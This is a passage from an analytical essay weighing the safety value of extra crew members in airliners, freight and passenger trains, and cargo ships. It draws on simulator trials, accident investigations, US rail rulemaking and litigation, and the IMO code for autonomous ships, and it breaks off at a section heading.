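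A much smaller risk would be enough to justify keeping the second pilot. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and the chance that it ends in a crash is one percentage point higher with a lone pilot than with a pair. The second pilot then prevents one crash in 10 million hours. For an airliner with 150 people on board, that is worth about **$213 an hour**, more than the $150 wage in the earlier example. A simulator trial would need about 300 runs without a crash to rule out a 1% crash rate. Each pilot can be properly surprised only once or so, so a realistic trial would need roughly 300 pilots flying alone.

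The NASA and FAA pilots met a failure on six flights out of eight, so they soon came to expect one. If part of a colleague's value is to steady a startled pilot, as in the Air France stall, the trial probably understates that value.

Other features of the trial make lone pilots look worse than they might be in practice. The pilots had no training in flying an airliner alone, and the cockpit and procedures were designed for two. The 737-800 also lacked the electronic checklists and system diagrams found in newer aircraft. We don't know whether these features outweigh the effect of the lack of surprise.

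We can't learn from the trial how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose them, or anything about failures that nobody thought to include. The trial is most useful for finding the tasks that overload a lone pilot. Hand-flying while searching for a checklist was clearly one, and choosing where to land may be another.

### A sleeping colleague

EASA commissioned a project on extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies while the other sleeps on board. The project ran from 2022 to 2025, and its trials had to test tiredness and waking up as well as workload.

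Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, planned to have ten crews each visit an Airbus A320 simulator twice. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, and each came once. The researchers suspect that the lack of pay, the timing and the political sensitivity of the subject discouraged pilots from taking part.

The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes after the announcement, an engine caught fire.

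According to the project's final report, 80% of crews reported high fatigue. That was four captains out of five, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Several captains believed they had briefly fallen asleep. But they had started the day short of sleep and weren't allowed coffee, and no crew flew the route with both pilots awake for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the fatigue came from flying alone. Flying alone may have added some, because captains said they moved around less and made fewer calls to avoid waking their colleague.

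The engine fire scenario showed no clear effect of having a newly woken first officer. Those crews released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 minute for crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. They also took longer to clear the warning, at 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3. However, one crew accounted for most of that gap, and this step isn't urgent.

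This is mildly reassuring, but the test was easy in some ways. The woken first officers with usable sleep recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep. They also had about four minutes to wake up fully before the fire. Fischer and colleagues add that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, generally affects accuracy more than speed, and they measured speed.

In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs. That worked because the captain was well. If the first officer had been woken because the captain had collapsed, nobody fit to fly would have been available.

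### The wrong airport

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the project's other trial, which took place in an Airbus A350 simulator over nine test days in September 2024. In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill. The other involved a double hydraulic failure. The resting pilots didn't sleep. They waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, knowing that something would cut their rest short. Niedermeier and Buch say the trial had too few participants to estimate how often any problem would occur.

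In its best-known finding, a pilot dealing with the sick passenger chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot came back and they went through the decision together. One mistake isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and a two-pilot crew might have made it too. But it fits with the NASA and FAA trial, where the lone pilots all settled for Denver. Choosing an airport means weighing weather, distance, runways and the state of the aircraft or passenger, and an alarm is unlikely to catch a poor choice.

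Zon and Roelen report in the project's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that almost all participants were worried about the missing cross-checks. Workload varied a lot between crews, and pilots who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had an easier time than those who waited. This matters for the procedure's design because the lone pilot has to decide to ask for help before becoming too busy to think about it.

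The procedure also required the returning pilot to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, to let any sleep inertia wear off. Most participants found this hard to follow, and several called a fixed wait unrealistic. Research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. An airline therefore couldn't assume that a woken pilot, especially a captain, would wait until fit to help.

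### What EASA concluded

In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently show extended minimum-crew operations to be as safe as two-pilot flying. In its summary, EASA says that, based on "the current cockpit design" and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated."

This verdict reflects missing proof. The trials had only a handful of crews and no crashes to compare, so they could not have shown that one pilot is unsafe. The verdict also covers only a lone pilot in cruise with a colleague on board. For flights with one pilot from takeoff to landing, the project produced only a preliminary review of the risks, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025).

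Much of the case for the verdict doesn't depend on the simulator trials. Detecting incapacitation is one of the main obstacles, for the reasons given earlier. Another is that a lone pilot can't leave the controls. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the other pilot's planned rest lasted two and a half, so the pilot flying alone could need a break before the rest ended.

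Missing details about manufacturers' planned systems also affected the verdict. We don't know why the manufacturers didn't supply them. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, lists Airbus, Embraer and Dassault among the members of the project's consultation group, so the researchers were at least in contact with them. Without the details, the researchers had to write generic procedures and test them in existing cockpits. The verdict is therefore good evidence against removing a pilot from today's aircraft and changing little else, but much weaker evidence about an aircraft designed for the purpose.

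### The dispute over one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can handle the remaining risks. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, most major manufacturers are working on single-pilot aircraft. Dubois, in *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, reports that Airbus is making progress with technology for smaller crews, but that more safety experts have become comfortable with keeping at least two people in the cockpit.

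Manufacturers can also point out that pilots already fly alone at times. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, with 20 minutes to recover afterwards. A fair comparison would therefore use two-pilot flights as airlines actually operate them, including the time one pilot flies alone. But a rest of two and a half hours is more than three times as long as the longest permitted nap, so even if short naps are safe, the longer rest may not be.

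The unions rely on the NASA and FAA trial. ALPA says the study concluded that single-pilot operations pose an unacceptable risk in an emergency, which is close to what the researchers wrote. Kramer and colleagues called single-pilot operations "not acceptable" because of the workload during the drive-shaft failure. However, they based this on pilots' ratings and mistakes, since every flight with that failure landed safely. They also wrote that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation, and manufacturers could say that this redesign is what they are trying to build.

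ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) adds that flying in pairs helps pilots learn. Pilots in the A320 trial also worried that long periods alone would leave experienced pilots less time to pass on what they know. A simulator trial lasting a day or two can't measure this. If they are right, the harm would appear years later, when first officers who had learned less became captains.

It is also unclear how much money the change would save. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, where airlines now carry extra pilots so that crews can rest. Zon and Roelen assumed that regulators would keep the present limits on working hours, so they did not expect airlines to save money through longer duty periods. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training. A cost-benefit case for smaller crews therefore needs evidence about savings as well as safety.

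As of late 2026, airlines still need two pilots on large passenger aircraft in Europe and the United States. European rules require two for commercial flights in any jet and in turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. Regulators do certify some small jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525, for one pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that the rule is stricter for large aircraft partly because a crash would kill many more people. In the value formula, too, the same chance of a rescue is worth more when there are more passengers to save.

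EASA has turned its rulemaking to what it calls the "smart cockpit", systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. Airlines would first use them with two pilots.

This order is sensible and would answer some of the open questions. With both pilots awake, an airline could compare how quickly a monitoring system and a human colleague detect that a pilot is drowsy. It could also count the system's false alarms over thousands of ordinary flights, which no simulator trial has time for. But a good record with two pilots would not show how one copes alone, because the colleague would still be there to catch mistakes the system missed.

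## Did railways become less safe when crews shrank?

Railways have been cutting crews since the 1960s, so we can examine their safety record, whereas airlines have not yet flown large passenger jets with one pilot. US derailments fell from over 3,000 in 1980 to under 500 in 2010, according to figures from the engineer George Bibel in Fortune (2015), even though freight crews had shrunk to two people by the 1990s.

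The railways did not become less safe overall as crews shrank, but this doesn't show that the cuts were harmless. Railways also bought better radios and trackside equipment that detects faults, and derailments might have fallen even further with larger crews. The current dispute is about going from two people to one. The US has much less evidence on that change, because its largest railroads still run main-line trains with at least two.

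### What a conductor does when a train stops

The engineer drives the train, and the conductor's help matters most when the train stops somewhere it shouldn't. Air can leak out of the air brakes, so US rules forbid relying on them to hold an unattended train. Somebody has to walk along the cars, tighten enough hand brakes, and check that they hold the train with the air brakes released. The Federal Railroad Administration argues that an engineer working alone could not do this without breaking the rules on brakes and train handling.

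Some trains are now nearly three miles long. A conductor walking at two miles an hour over loose stone would need about an hour and a half to reach the far end, but the engineer can stay at the controls and talk to the dispatcher in the meantime. If the train is blocking a road crossing, the conductor can uncouple the cars and the engineer can pull the front part forward to open it.

Other emergencies are over in seconds. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the US rule on crew size in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The ruling recounts a former engineer's testimony about a young child on the track. The horn and bell had no effect, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child visually. The engineer believed this saved the child's life.

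Positive train control brakes a train automatically to prevent collisions, speeding on curves and a few other errors, but the agency lists eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. The system also covers only about 42% of the US network and sometimes fails.

Union Pacific, one of the largest railroads, wants to test moving conductors off the train and having ground-based "expeditors" each help several trains in an area. An expeditor with a truck might well reach a broken car two miles back sooner than a conductor on foot, but could not have warned the child. How much the plan would reduce safety therefore depends on how many emergencies can wait for someone to drive there, and the agency's accident statistics don't show that.

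### Would a second person have prevented Lac-Mégantic?

The US dispute began with an accident in Canada. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train of 72 oil tank cars on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes but tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the air brakes helped to hold the train. After he left for a hotel, a fire broke out on the lead locomotive. Firefighters shut down its engine, and the air brakes slowly leaked. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the explosions and fire killed 47 people.

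A second crew member could have set more hand brakes or insisted on a proper test, but might still have left the train unsecured. Investigators estimated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, while the company's instructions required at least nine. A colleague checking against that minimum would have added only two, leaving the train far short of what it needed. Only a test with all the air brakes released would have revealed the problem, and someone trained by the same company might have skipped that too. The second person would probably also have been at the hotel when the fire started.

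As the dissenting judge in the Eleventh Circuit case points out, Canada's investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the accident. They also did not rule out that a second person would have made a difference. CMAP's *Rail safety proposed rule on minimum staffing announced*, from a planning agency for the Chicago region, attributes the disaster to a one-person crew that failed to secure the train properly. The train was not properly secured, but a two-person crew could have made the same mistake.

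The US rail regulator considered Lac-Mégantic alongside an accident five months later at Casselton, North Dakota, where an oil train hit a derailed grain train. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three, and some crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. The regulator first thought that a lone engineer could not have done as much. In 2019 it decided that a lone engineer with a well-planned emergency procedure could have achieved the same response. The regulator had changed its guess about what a lone engineer could have done, and no new evidence about Casselton explains the change.

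### The US rule

The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016 but admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal, citing the same lack of statistics, and tried to override state laws that required larger crews. A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, holding that missing data could not justify what amounted to national permission for one-person crews.

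The agency tried again in 2022 and adopted a rule in April 2024. Trains need two crew members unless an exception applies. The main ones for freight are:

| Railroad | When it may use a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Small or regional, with a one-person operation at least two years old | After notifying the agency, even with hazardous cargo it already carries this way |
| Small or regional, starting a new operation without the most hazardous cargo | After notifying the agency |
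| Small or regional, starting to carry the most hazardous cargo | Only with the agency's approval |
| One of the largest railroads | Only with the agency's approval |

Railroads that use the notification route also need an alerter in the locomotive, regular communication with the lone crew member, and a plan for emergencies in which a conductor would have helped. A railroad that needs approval must submit a risk assessment to pass the equivalence test.

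The two-year exception is a lenient test of safety. A railroad that ran one train 50 miles a day would cover 36,500 miles in two years. At the national rate, human error would cause an average of less than a tenth of an accident over that distance. The exception makes more sense as a way to avoid disrupting small businesses.

### What the agency knew about crew size

The agency relied partly on six research reports that describe how engineers and conductors share information, notice each other's mistakes and solve problems together. The reports make it plausible that a second person helps, but none compares accident rates.

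It also cited a rise in the rate of accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022, an increase of 41%. But the largest railroads ran their main lines with at least two people, so much of the increase presumably happened on trains that had a conductor. The increase may be a reason to worry about longer trains or poor training, but it can't show that removing the conductor would cause more accidents. One could even cite it as evidence that conductors don't prevent enough of them.

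The public comments overwhelmingly favoured the rule, with only 64 of about 13,441 individual commenters opposed. More than half of the individual comments were form letters from unions or other groups, so the count mostly measures how well supporters organised. The first-hand stories are more useful because they identify tasks, such as warning the child, that an automated system would have to take over, though they can't show how often those tasks matter.

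Sources disagree on how many railroads use one-person crews. The small railroads' trade group counted 420 with one crew member in the locomotive, according to the Association of American Railroads, while the agency counted seven. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a railroad can have one person in the locomotive and another following in a truck. We also don't know how many miles one-person crews travel, so we can't calculate their accident rate.

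*What the data say about train crew size*, published by Aii, a think tank that opposed the rule, concludes that the accident data do not demonstrate a need for larger crews. It also recommends a pilot programme and accident forms that record how many crew members were on the train and where they were. These recommendations are sensible, but they weaken the conclusion, because data that don't show where the crew was are poor evidence that another crew member would not have helped.

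### What the cost estimate left out

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, discounted at 7% a year. That is less than half the value of one statistical life. About two thirds of the money is for alerters, most of the rest is for paperwork, risk assessments and government administration, and none is for conductors.

The agency could not put a money value on the benefits, so it described them:

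- a train is less likely to run on after a lone engineer collapses
- lone crew members are safer, because someone stays in contact with them
- railroads plan for derailments, chemical leaks and blocked crossings before removing the conductor
- the agency learns where one-person crews operate and how safe they are.

The first of these benefits is the most concrete, and it comes from the alerter, a device for trains that have no second crew member. The alerter also accounts for most of the cost. The analysis therefore provides very little evidence of what a conductor is worth.

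The agency left wages out of the rule's costs because the largest railroads already had two-person crews and could apply to use one-person crews. But it justified the rule by arguing that, without it, railroads might cut crews in ways that added risk. The rule prevents accidents only if railroads would otherwise have cut crews, and in that case it also costs them the wages they would have saved. A fair analysis has to make the same assumption about crew cuts when estimating both costs and benefits.

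A rough calculation, using invented figures for pay and speed, shows how costly the extra accidents would have to be to justify keeping conductors. If a conductor costs $60 an hour and the train averages 20 miles an hour, the post costs $3 a mile, or $3 million per million train miles. Suppose removing conductors doubled the rate of accidents from human error, adding 1.34 per million train miles. Keeping conductors would then break even if those extra accidents cost an average of $2.2 million each. Most would probably cost much less, since the count includes minor derailments.

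A single disaster could reverse that result. At the US value of a statistical life, the deaths at Lac-Mégantic alone come to $667 million, enough to pay for conductors over 222 million train miles. If a conductor would have had only a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, the expected benefit would pay for 22 million miles. Nobody has good estimates of how often such disasters threaten or how often a second crew member would prevent one.

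### Why the court upheld the rule

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected their case two to one. The challengers had argued that Congress let the agency make safety rules only "as necessary", and that a rule without good evidence could not be necessary. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, read the phrase as letting the agency decide when to act.

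The majority held that an agency does not need "gold-standard quantitative data". Major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, so demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting until enough one-person trains had crashed to provide it. Rosenbaum quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, which said that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent one.

The majority found four reasonable grounds for the rule. Trains were getting longer and accidents from human error were increasing, which called for caution. Research had raised concerns about engineers working alone. Positive train control was still new and unreliable. Public commenters gave first-hand accounts of conductors preventing harm. The railroads had produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference.

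Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, first because the agency had not properly explained why it had changed its position since 2019. It relied on the same six research reports it had found inadequate that year. Its evidence that trains were getting longer came from a study covering 2008 to 2017, and its evidence about new technology came from a report published in 2009. The majority replied that a court had cancelled the 2019 decision, so there was no policy left to change, and that the agency had explained itself well enough anyway.

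Branch also objected that the agency had not counted the extra crew members' wages. The agency called those costs avoidable because railroads could apply to use one-person crews, but its lawyer told the court that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule. The majority thought the railroads had not shown that the wage costs were large. The 2016 estimate put the cost of extra crew members at only about $2 million over ten years after applying the exceptions.

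Branch is right that the agency had learned almost nothing new about crew size, but the majority may also be right that the law allowed it to act anyway. The court had to decide whether the agency acted reasonably, which is much easier than deciding whether two people are safer than one.

Because there is so little data, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2019 the agency would not restrict one-person crews without proof that they were dangerous, and there was none. Since 2024 the largest railroads have had to show that one-person crews are as safe as two-person crews, a task they call virtually impossible. The final rule made this somewhat easier by accepting risk assessments without numbers, which helps railroads with little data but leaves more to the reviewer's judgment.

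After the ruling, the railroads' associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no further appeal or repeal. The rule's future is less certain than the ruling suggests. The Trump administration defended it in court in 2025 (the rail union SMART-TD, 2025), but the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since proposed scrapping another 2024 rule, on certifying signal workers.

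First Coast Railroad applied for approval to run trains with one-person crews, and Georgia Central Railway filed a similar application for two routes, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026). Any railroad that wins approval has to send the agency safety data every year, so the agency could eventually get some of the evidence it lacked when it wrote the rule.

### Railways that already run with one person or none

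Other countries have far more experience with one-person trains. According to Railway Age's *Single-Person Crews*, the Association of American Railroads hired the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to study them, partly to refute the agency's doubts. Oliver Wyman found that crew size was not the deciding factor in European rail safety and credited investment in track and technology. Railway Age's *Two arguments on two-person crews* quotes the association's then president, Edward Hamberger, as saying the firm's analysis "proves railroads can safely operate with one-person crews".

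European experience suggests that freight trains can run safely with one driver, but it doesn't show what would happen if a US railroad removed the conductor and changed nothing else. European freight trains average about 40 cars, while many US trains have more than 150. European dispatchers can set signals and track switches remotely, so a lone driver rarely has to climb down to move a switch. The European Union also requires the equivalent of an alerter, a device that stops the train if the driver doesn't respond, and Germany requires a second crew member when that device fails.

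The Federal Railroad Administration also objected to an earlier Oliver Wyman study, from 2015, of accidents that a larger crew might have prevented. It objected because the study left out close calls and the chance that a crew already on the scene would limit the damage sooner. Those are two of the main reasons for having a conductor, so omitting them tends to make the job look less useful than it is.

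A 1997 review for the Government of Canada found that railways using one-person crews considered their safety record excellent and did not think a second person would improve it. They knew their own operations well, but they also saved money by employing fewer people, so their opinion is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates would be.

On British driver-only trains, the driver closes the doors and checks that it is safe to leave, which a guard does on other trains. After long strikes over this practice, Britain's rail regulator concluded in 2017 that it was safe with suitable equipment, procedures and training. But driver-only routes tend to have modern signalling, power-operated doors, and cameras or mirrors that show the driver the platform, so a lower accident rate there could come from the equipment rather than from how the trains are crewed.

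The term "driver-only" can also mislead, because some of these trains normally carry a second employee who helps passengers but does not work the doors. If accident statistics count them as one-person trains, the statistics are weak evidence about what happens when the driver is the only employee on board. They are also better evidence about people caught in doors than about fires or evacuations.

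Crews have shrunk most on driverless metros, many of which run with no staff on board. Unlike freight trains in open country, these trains are short, usually run in tunnels or behind fences, and have no road crossings. The next station is also often a minute or two away, so a train in trouble can usually reach staff and a platform quickly.

Even a before-and-after comparison on one line can be misleading. Paris converted Line 1 of its metro to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, and installed platform doors as part of the same project. Platform doors prevent people from falling or jumping onto the track, whether or not the train has a driver. If accidents fell, we would have to subtract the effect of the doors before attributing any of the improvement to removing drivers. Driverless metros also keep staff in control rooms and stations, so they have moved some of their standby workers rather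 than eliminated them.

Railways can run safely with very small crews if they build the system for it. This is good evidence against any claim that a train always needs two people. But the railways that cut crews also tended to have better signals, shorter trains or protected platforms, so we can't tell from their records how much safety the extra crew had added.

### An emergency that signalling cannot prevent

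On the evening of 1 November 2025, an attacker began stabbing passengers on an express train from Doncaster to London, soon after it left Peterborough. The driver contacted the signallers, who switched the train to a track where it could stop at Huntingdon, a station it would normally have passed. Police arrested a suspect there eight minutes after the first emergency call. Eleven people needed hospital treatment, including Samir Zitouni, a member of the on-board staff who had tried to protect passengers. Police said his actions had saved lives.

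The driver would have done the same on a driver-only train. A driverless train could also have stopped at Huntingdon if someone in a control room had learned of the attack and understood it quickly enough. Only someone among the passengers could have done what Zitouni did. He worked in customer service, so a rule about how many people it takes to operate a train would not have put him on board.

It is still hard to say how much safety a staff member adds in an attack. Passengers also protected one another, and one of them might have stepped in if Zitouni had not been on board. Staff who confront an attacker can be badly hurt, as Zitouni was, and that harm should be counted too. Attacks like this are so rare that comparing staffed and unstaffed trains would probably take decades to show a difference.

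The Huntingdon attack shows a gap in how most railways compare crew sizes. Statistics on derailments, signals and doors would not capture a worker's protection of passengers from a knife. An operator that judged on-board staff only by those statistics could remove them, see no change in its accident record, and still leave passengers with less help in an attack.

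## What does a ship lose when nobody is on board?

The train in the Huntingdon attack reached a station within minutes, but a cargo ship in mid-ocean may be days from help. At 12 knots, a tug needs more than five days to cover 1,500 nautical miles. Until help arrives, the crew has to fight fires, make repairs and carry out rescues itself.

A crew reduces losses by preventing accidents and by limiting the damage when they happen. For example, an officer who sees another ship can turn away, and an engineer can put out a fire. Automation may well keep a better lookout than a tired officer, but it can't carry a hose into a burning hold. An unmanned ship could therefore have fewer accidents than a crewed one and still lose more in total.

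Crews sometimes fail to limit the damage. When the car carrier Felicity Ace caught fire near the Azores in February 2022, all 22 people on board abandoned it, and it sank about two weeks later with some 4,000 cars. A cargo fire on the container ship Maersk Honam in 2018 killed five of its 27 crew, deaths that would not have happened on an uncrewed ship. Any estimate of a crew's value has to include deaths like these as well as the fires that crews put out.

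### Smaller crews and tired officers

The National Academies' 1990 study of crew size found that shipping had become safer while crews shrank, with no evidence that smaller crews had caused more accidents. But accident records rarely showed how many people had been on board, so the study could not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of better ships and equipment. It recommended that the US Coast Guard work out crew sizes from the tasks the crew must do, including in emergencies.

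Even the smallest crew that study compared had 11 people. Some coastal ships have only two officers to keep watch, often in alternating six-hour shifts. In 2004, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed 66 accidents and near collisions and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. The branch wanted most ships over 500 gross tons to carry a master and at least two other watchkeeping officers.

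The review identifies a plausible way for small crews to cause accidents. If a lone officer falls asleep, the autopilot can hold the ship on course until it hits something. An owner could fix this by hiring another officer or by giving the night watch to a system that doesn't sleep. The review doesn't show how much riskier a lone officer is, because nobody knew how many hours ships sailed safely with one.

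### Replaying accidents without the crew

Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, examined reports on 100 accidents from 1999 to 2015. For each accident, they asked whether it would have happened on an unmanned ship and whether the consequences would have been different. They concluded that collisions and groundings would probably become less common, but fires and structural failures could do much more damage.

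This would be expected if collisions often begin with a mistake on the bridge, while fires often begin in machinery or cargo. Removing the crew would remove some causes of fire, such as cooking and welding, but also the people who investigate smoke and cool the neighbouring compartments. Wróbel, Krata and Montewka pointed out in an earlier paper, *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels*, that an unmanned ship's survival would depend on how well its designers had foreseen the accident, and possibly on help from remote operators.

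The European Maritime Safety Agency attributed 62% of 880 accidents between 2011 and 2015 to human error. If unmanned ships avoided all of these accidents and had no new kinds, there would be 38% as many accidents as now. Total losses would still rise if the average loss per accident became more than 2.6 times as large. The assumption about human error is optimistic, because the people who design the software, maintain the engines and work in the remote control centres can also make mistakes.

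Like counts of pilots' errors, these replays leave out the accidents crews prevented. *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation* (2019) sets out a fuller comparison, which would include the accidents crews prevent today and the new ones autonomous ships might have. Leaving out either group makes unmanned ships look safer than they are.

The replays could also be too pessimistic about fire. Many engine rooms have systems that smother a fire with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone still inside. A crew therefore has to evacuate the room and account for everyone before releasing the gas, whereas a ship with nobody on board could release it at once. How much worse a fire would be on an unmanned ship depends on whether designers take advantage of this, which can't be learned from old accident reports.

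### Counting the people who are no longer in danger

On a cargo ship, the harm term in the value formula includes danger to the crew. Here is an example with invented numbers for 1,000 cargo ships over one year.

| | With crews | Without crews |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and groundings | 20 × $2 million = $40 million | 12 × $2 million = $24 million |
| Fires and structural failures | 5 × $4 million = $20 million | 5 × $12 million = $60 million |
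| Total damage to property | $60 million | $84 million |
| Crew deaths | 4 × $14.2 million = $56.8 million | 0 |
| Total loss | **$116.8 million** | **$84 million** |

Removing the crews produces a net loss of $24 million a year if we count only property, but a net gain of $32.8 million a year if we also count the crews' lives. The break-even point is about 1.7 crew deaths a year.

The count should include people who die in falls, in tanks without enough oxygen or when a mooring rope snaps, even if the ship is undamaged. A study of ship accidents alone would miss these deaths and understate the benefit of removing the crew. But some of the danger would shift to others, such as repair workers who board in port. If unmanned ships also caused three more deaths a year on other ships or on shore, the advantage in the example would disappear.

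This benefit matters much less for airliners. Removing the second pilot takes one person out of danger but leaves the other pilot and perhaps 150 passengers on board. A cargo ship may have nobody on board except the crew.

A small crew could also be worse than either a large one or none. Suppose it takes eight people to fight a serious engine-room fire. Cutting a crew from 20 to six would leave six people in danger and unable to fight it. An owner who plans to reduce the crew gradually should therefore check each step separately, because the intermediate steps may be unsafe even if the final design is safe.

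### Four minutes on the Dali

At 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore, about 3,200 feet from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. A label on a signal wire had kept the wire from fitting properly into its terminal, and the connection failed. Eight seconds later the main engine shut down because its cooling pump had no power. The ship hit the bridge four minutes and nine seconds after the first blackout, killing six people who were repairing the road.

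The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US accident investigators' final report, gives the timing of each attempt to prevent the collision or limit the harm.

| Time before impact | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 min 11 s | The electrician closed two circuit breakers by hand | Most power returned, but the engine stayed off |
| 3 min 11 s | The senior harbour pilot called a dispatcher on shore to get the bridge closed | The dispatcher alerted the bridge authority |
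| 2 min 31 s | The pilot called for a tug | The nearest one to respond was 16 minutes away |
| 2 min 7 s | The pilot ordered the crew to drop an anchor | The chain ran out about ten seconds before impact |
| 1 min 46 s | The pilot ordered the rudder hard to port | The rudder had little effect without the propeller |
| 1 min 23 s | The pilot tried the bow thruster, a sideways propeller | It was off, and would not have worked at that speed |
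| 48 s | Police blocked both ends of the bridge | No traffic was crossing when the ship hit |

The crew and pilots could not save the bridge, which will cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion to replace. The NTSB concluded that they acted in good time but that the ship lost propulsion too close to the bridge. Dropping the anchor at once would probably not have changed the ship's course enough to miss the bridge.

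The pilot's seven-second phone call was much more useful. The bridge carried over 34,000 vehicles a day, an average of about 24 a minute. If traffic at that hour was a tenth of the average, two or three vehicles a minute would have driven onto it. The call probably saved several lives.

The pilot deserves only part of the credit. Police were already at both ends of the bridge because of the roadworks, and without them the call might have come too late. The dispatcher and the authority's duty officer also had to pass the message on quickly. Nobody warned the road workers, who might otherwise have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up.

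The crew had also made the ship slower to recover. For at least seven months, engineers had used a pump meant for flushing pipes to supply fuel to two generators. That pump did not restart automatically after the first blackout, so the generators ran short of fuel and the ship lost power again. They had also left the breakers in manual mode. In automatic mode, power would have returned after 10 seconds instead of 58.

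If the Dali had been unmanned, the loose wire could still have caused the first blackout. But a ship without a crew would need breakers and fuel pumps that restart by themselves, so steering would probably have returned sooner and the second blackout might not have happened. The engine would still have shut down unless its designers had changed that too. The investigators did not find that restoring electrical power faster would have saved the bridge.

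An operator on shore could have made the pilot's phone call, perhaps sooner, but only after realising that the ship was out of control. During the blackout, the Dali's data recorder stopped logging instrument data, although a separate transmitter kept broadcasting the ship's position and speed. If the link to shore had relied on the power that failed, the blackout would have cut off the operator as well as disabling the ship.

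Monitoring from shore can also miss problems. The Dali's operator could monitor the ship's equipment in real time, and its experts were in touch with the crew at least daily, but they still did not know about the fuel pump.

Removing the crew would have protected few people in this accident, since only one of the 23 people on board was hurt, and only slightly. The Dali's voyage to Sri Lanka would have taken 27 days, so its crew faced most of their danger at sea, but the danger to the public was greatest near port. An owner could therefore put people on board only for the harbour, as ships already do with a local pilot.

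### What the new code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers ships that sail by themselves or under remote control, including those with some crew on board. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary.

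Every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master can work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but must be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at a time.

Operators must be able to understand, supervise and override the automation. Under the code, they should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, which makes them standby workers whenever the automation is in control. The code also requires that they have enough time and information to understand the situation before they take over, a standard that would have been hard to meet on the Dali.

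A system can steer a ship by itself while a person keeps the power to stop it. Requiring human oversight therefore conflicts less with defining autonomy as operation without human intervention than Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The code's adopted text also lets remote operators fill the minimum crew posts, which Friedman, working from a draft, thought had to be filled by people on board.

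The code requires equipment that detects and locates a fire, tracks whether it is growing and lets operators control the extinguishing systems remotely. If a fire damages a compartment that controls the ship, the ship must stay under control or enter a fallback state, a planned safe condition such as lying at anchor. The ship must be able to share information with outside firefighters. In mid-ocean, the main problem is how long they would take to arrive, and the code sets no limit on that.

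A ship without a crew may also be the nearest one to somebody in the water. According to MarineLink, IMO's safety committee decided in 2025 that unmanned ships should be able to help people in distress. Under the adopted code, survivors must be able to use the rescue equipment without a crew's help, and the ship must have somewhere safe for them to stay. This would help someone who can climb aboard, but an unconscious swimmer may need a person to pull them out. Safety statistics for unmanned ships would miss that loss, because the swimmer came from another ship.

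### Who decides how many people are enough?

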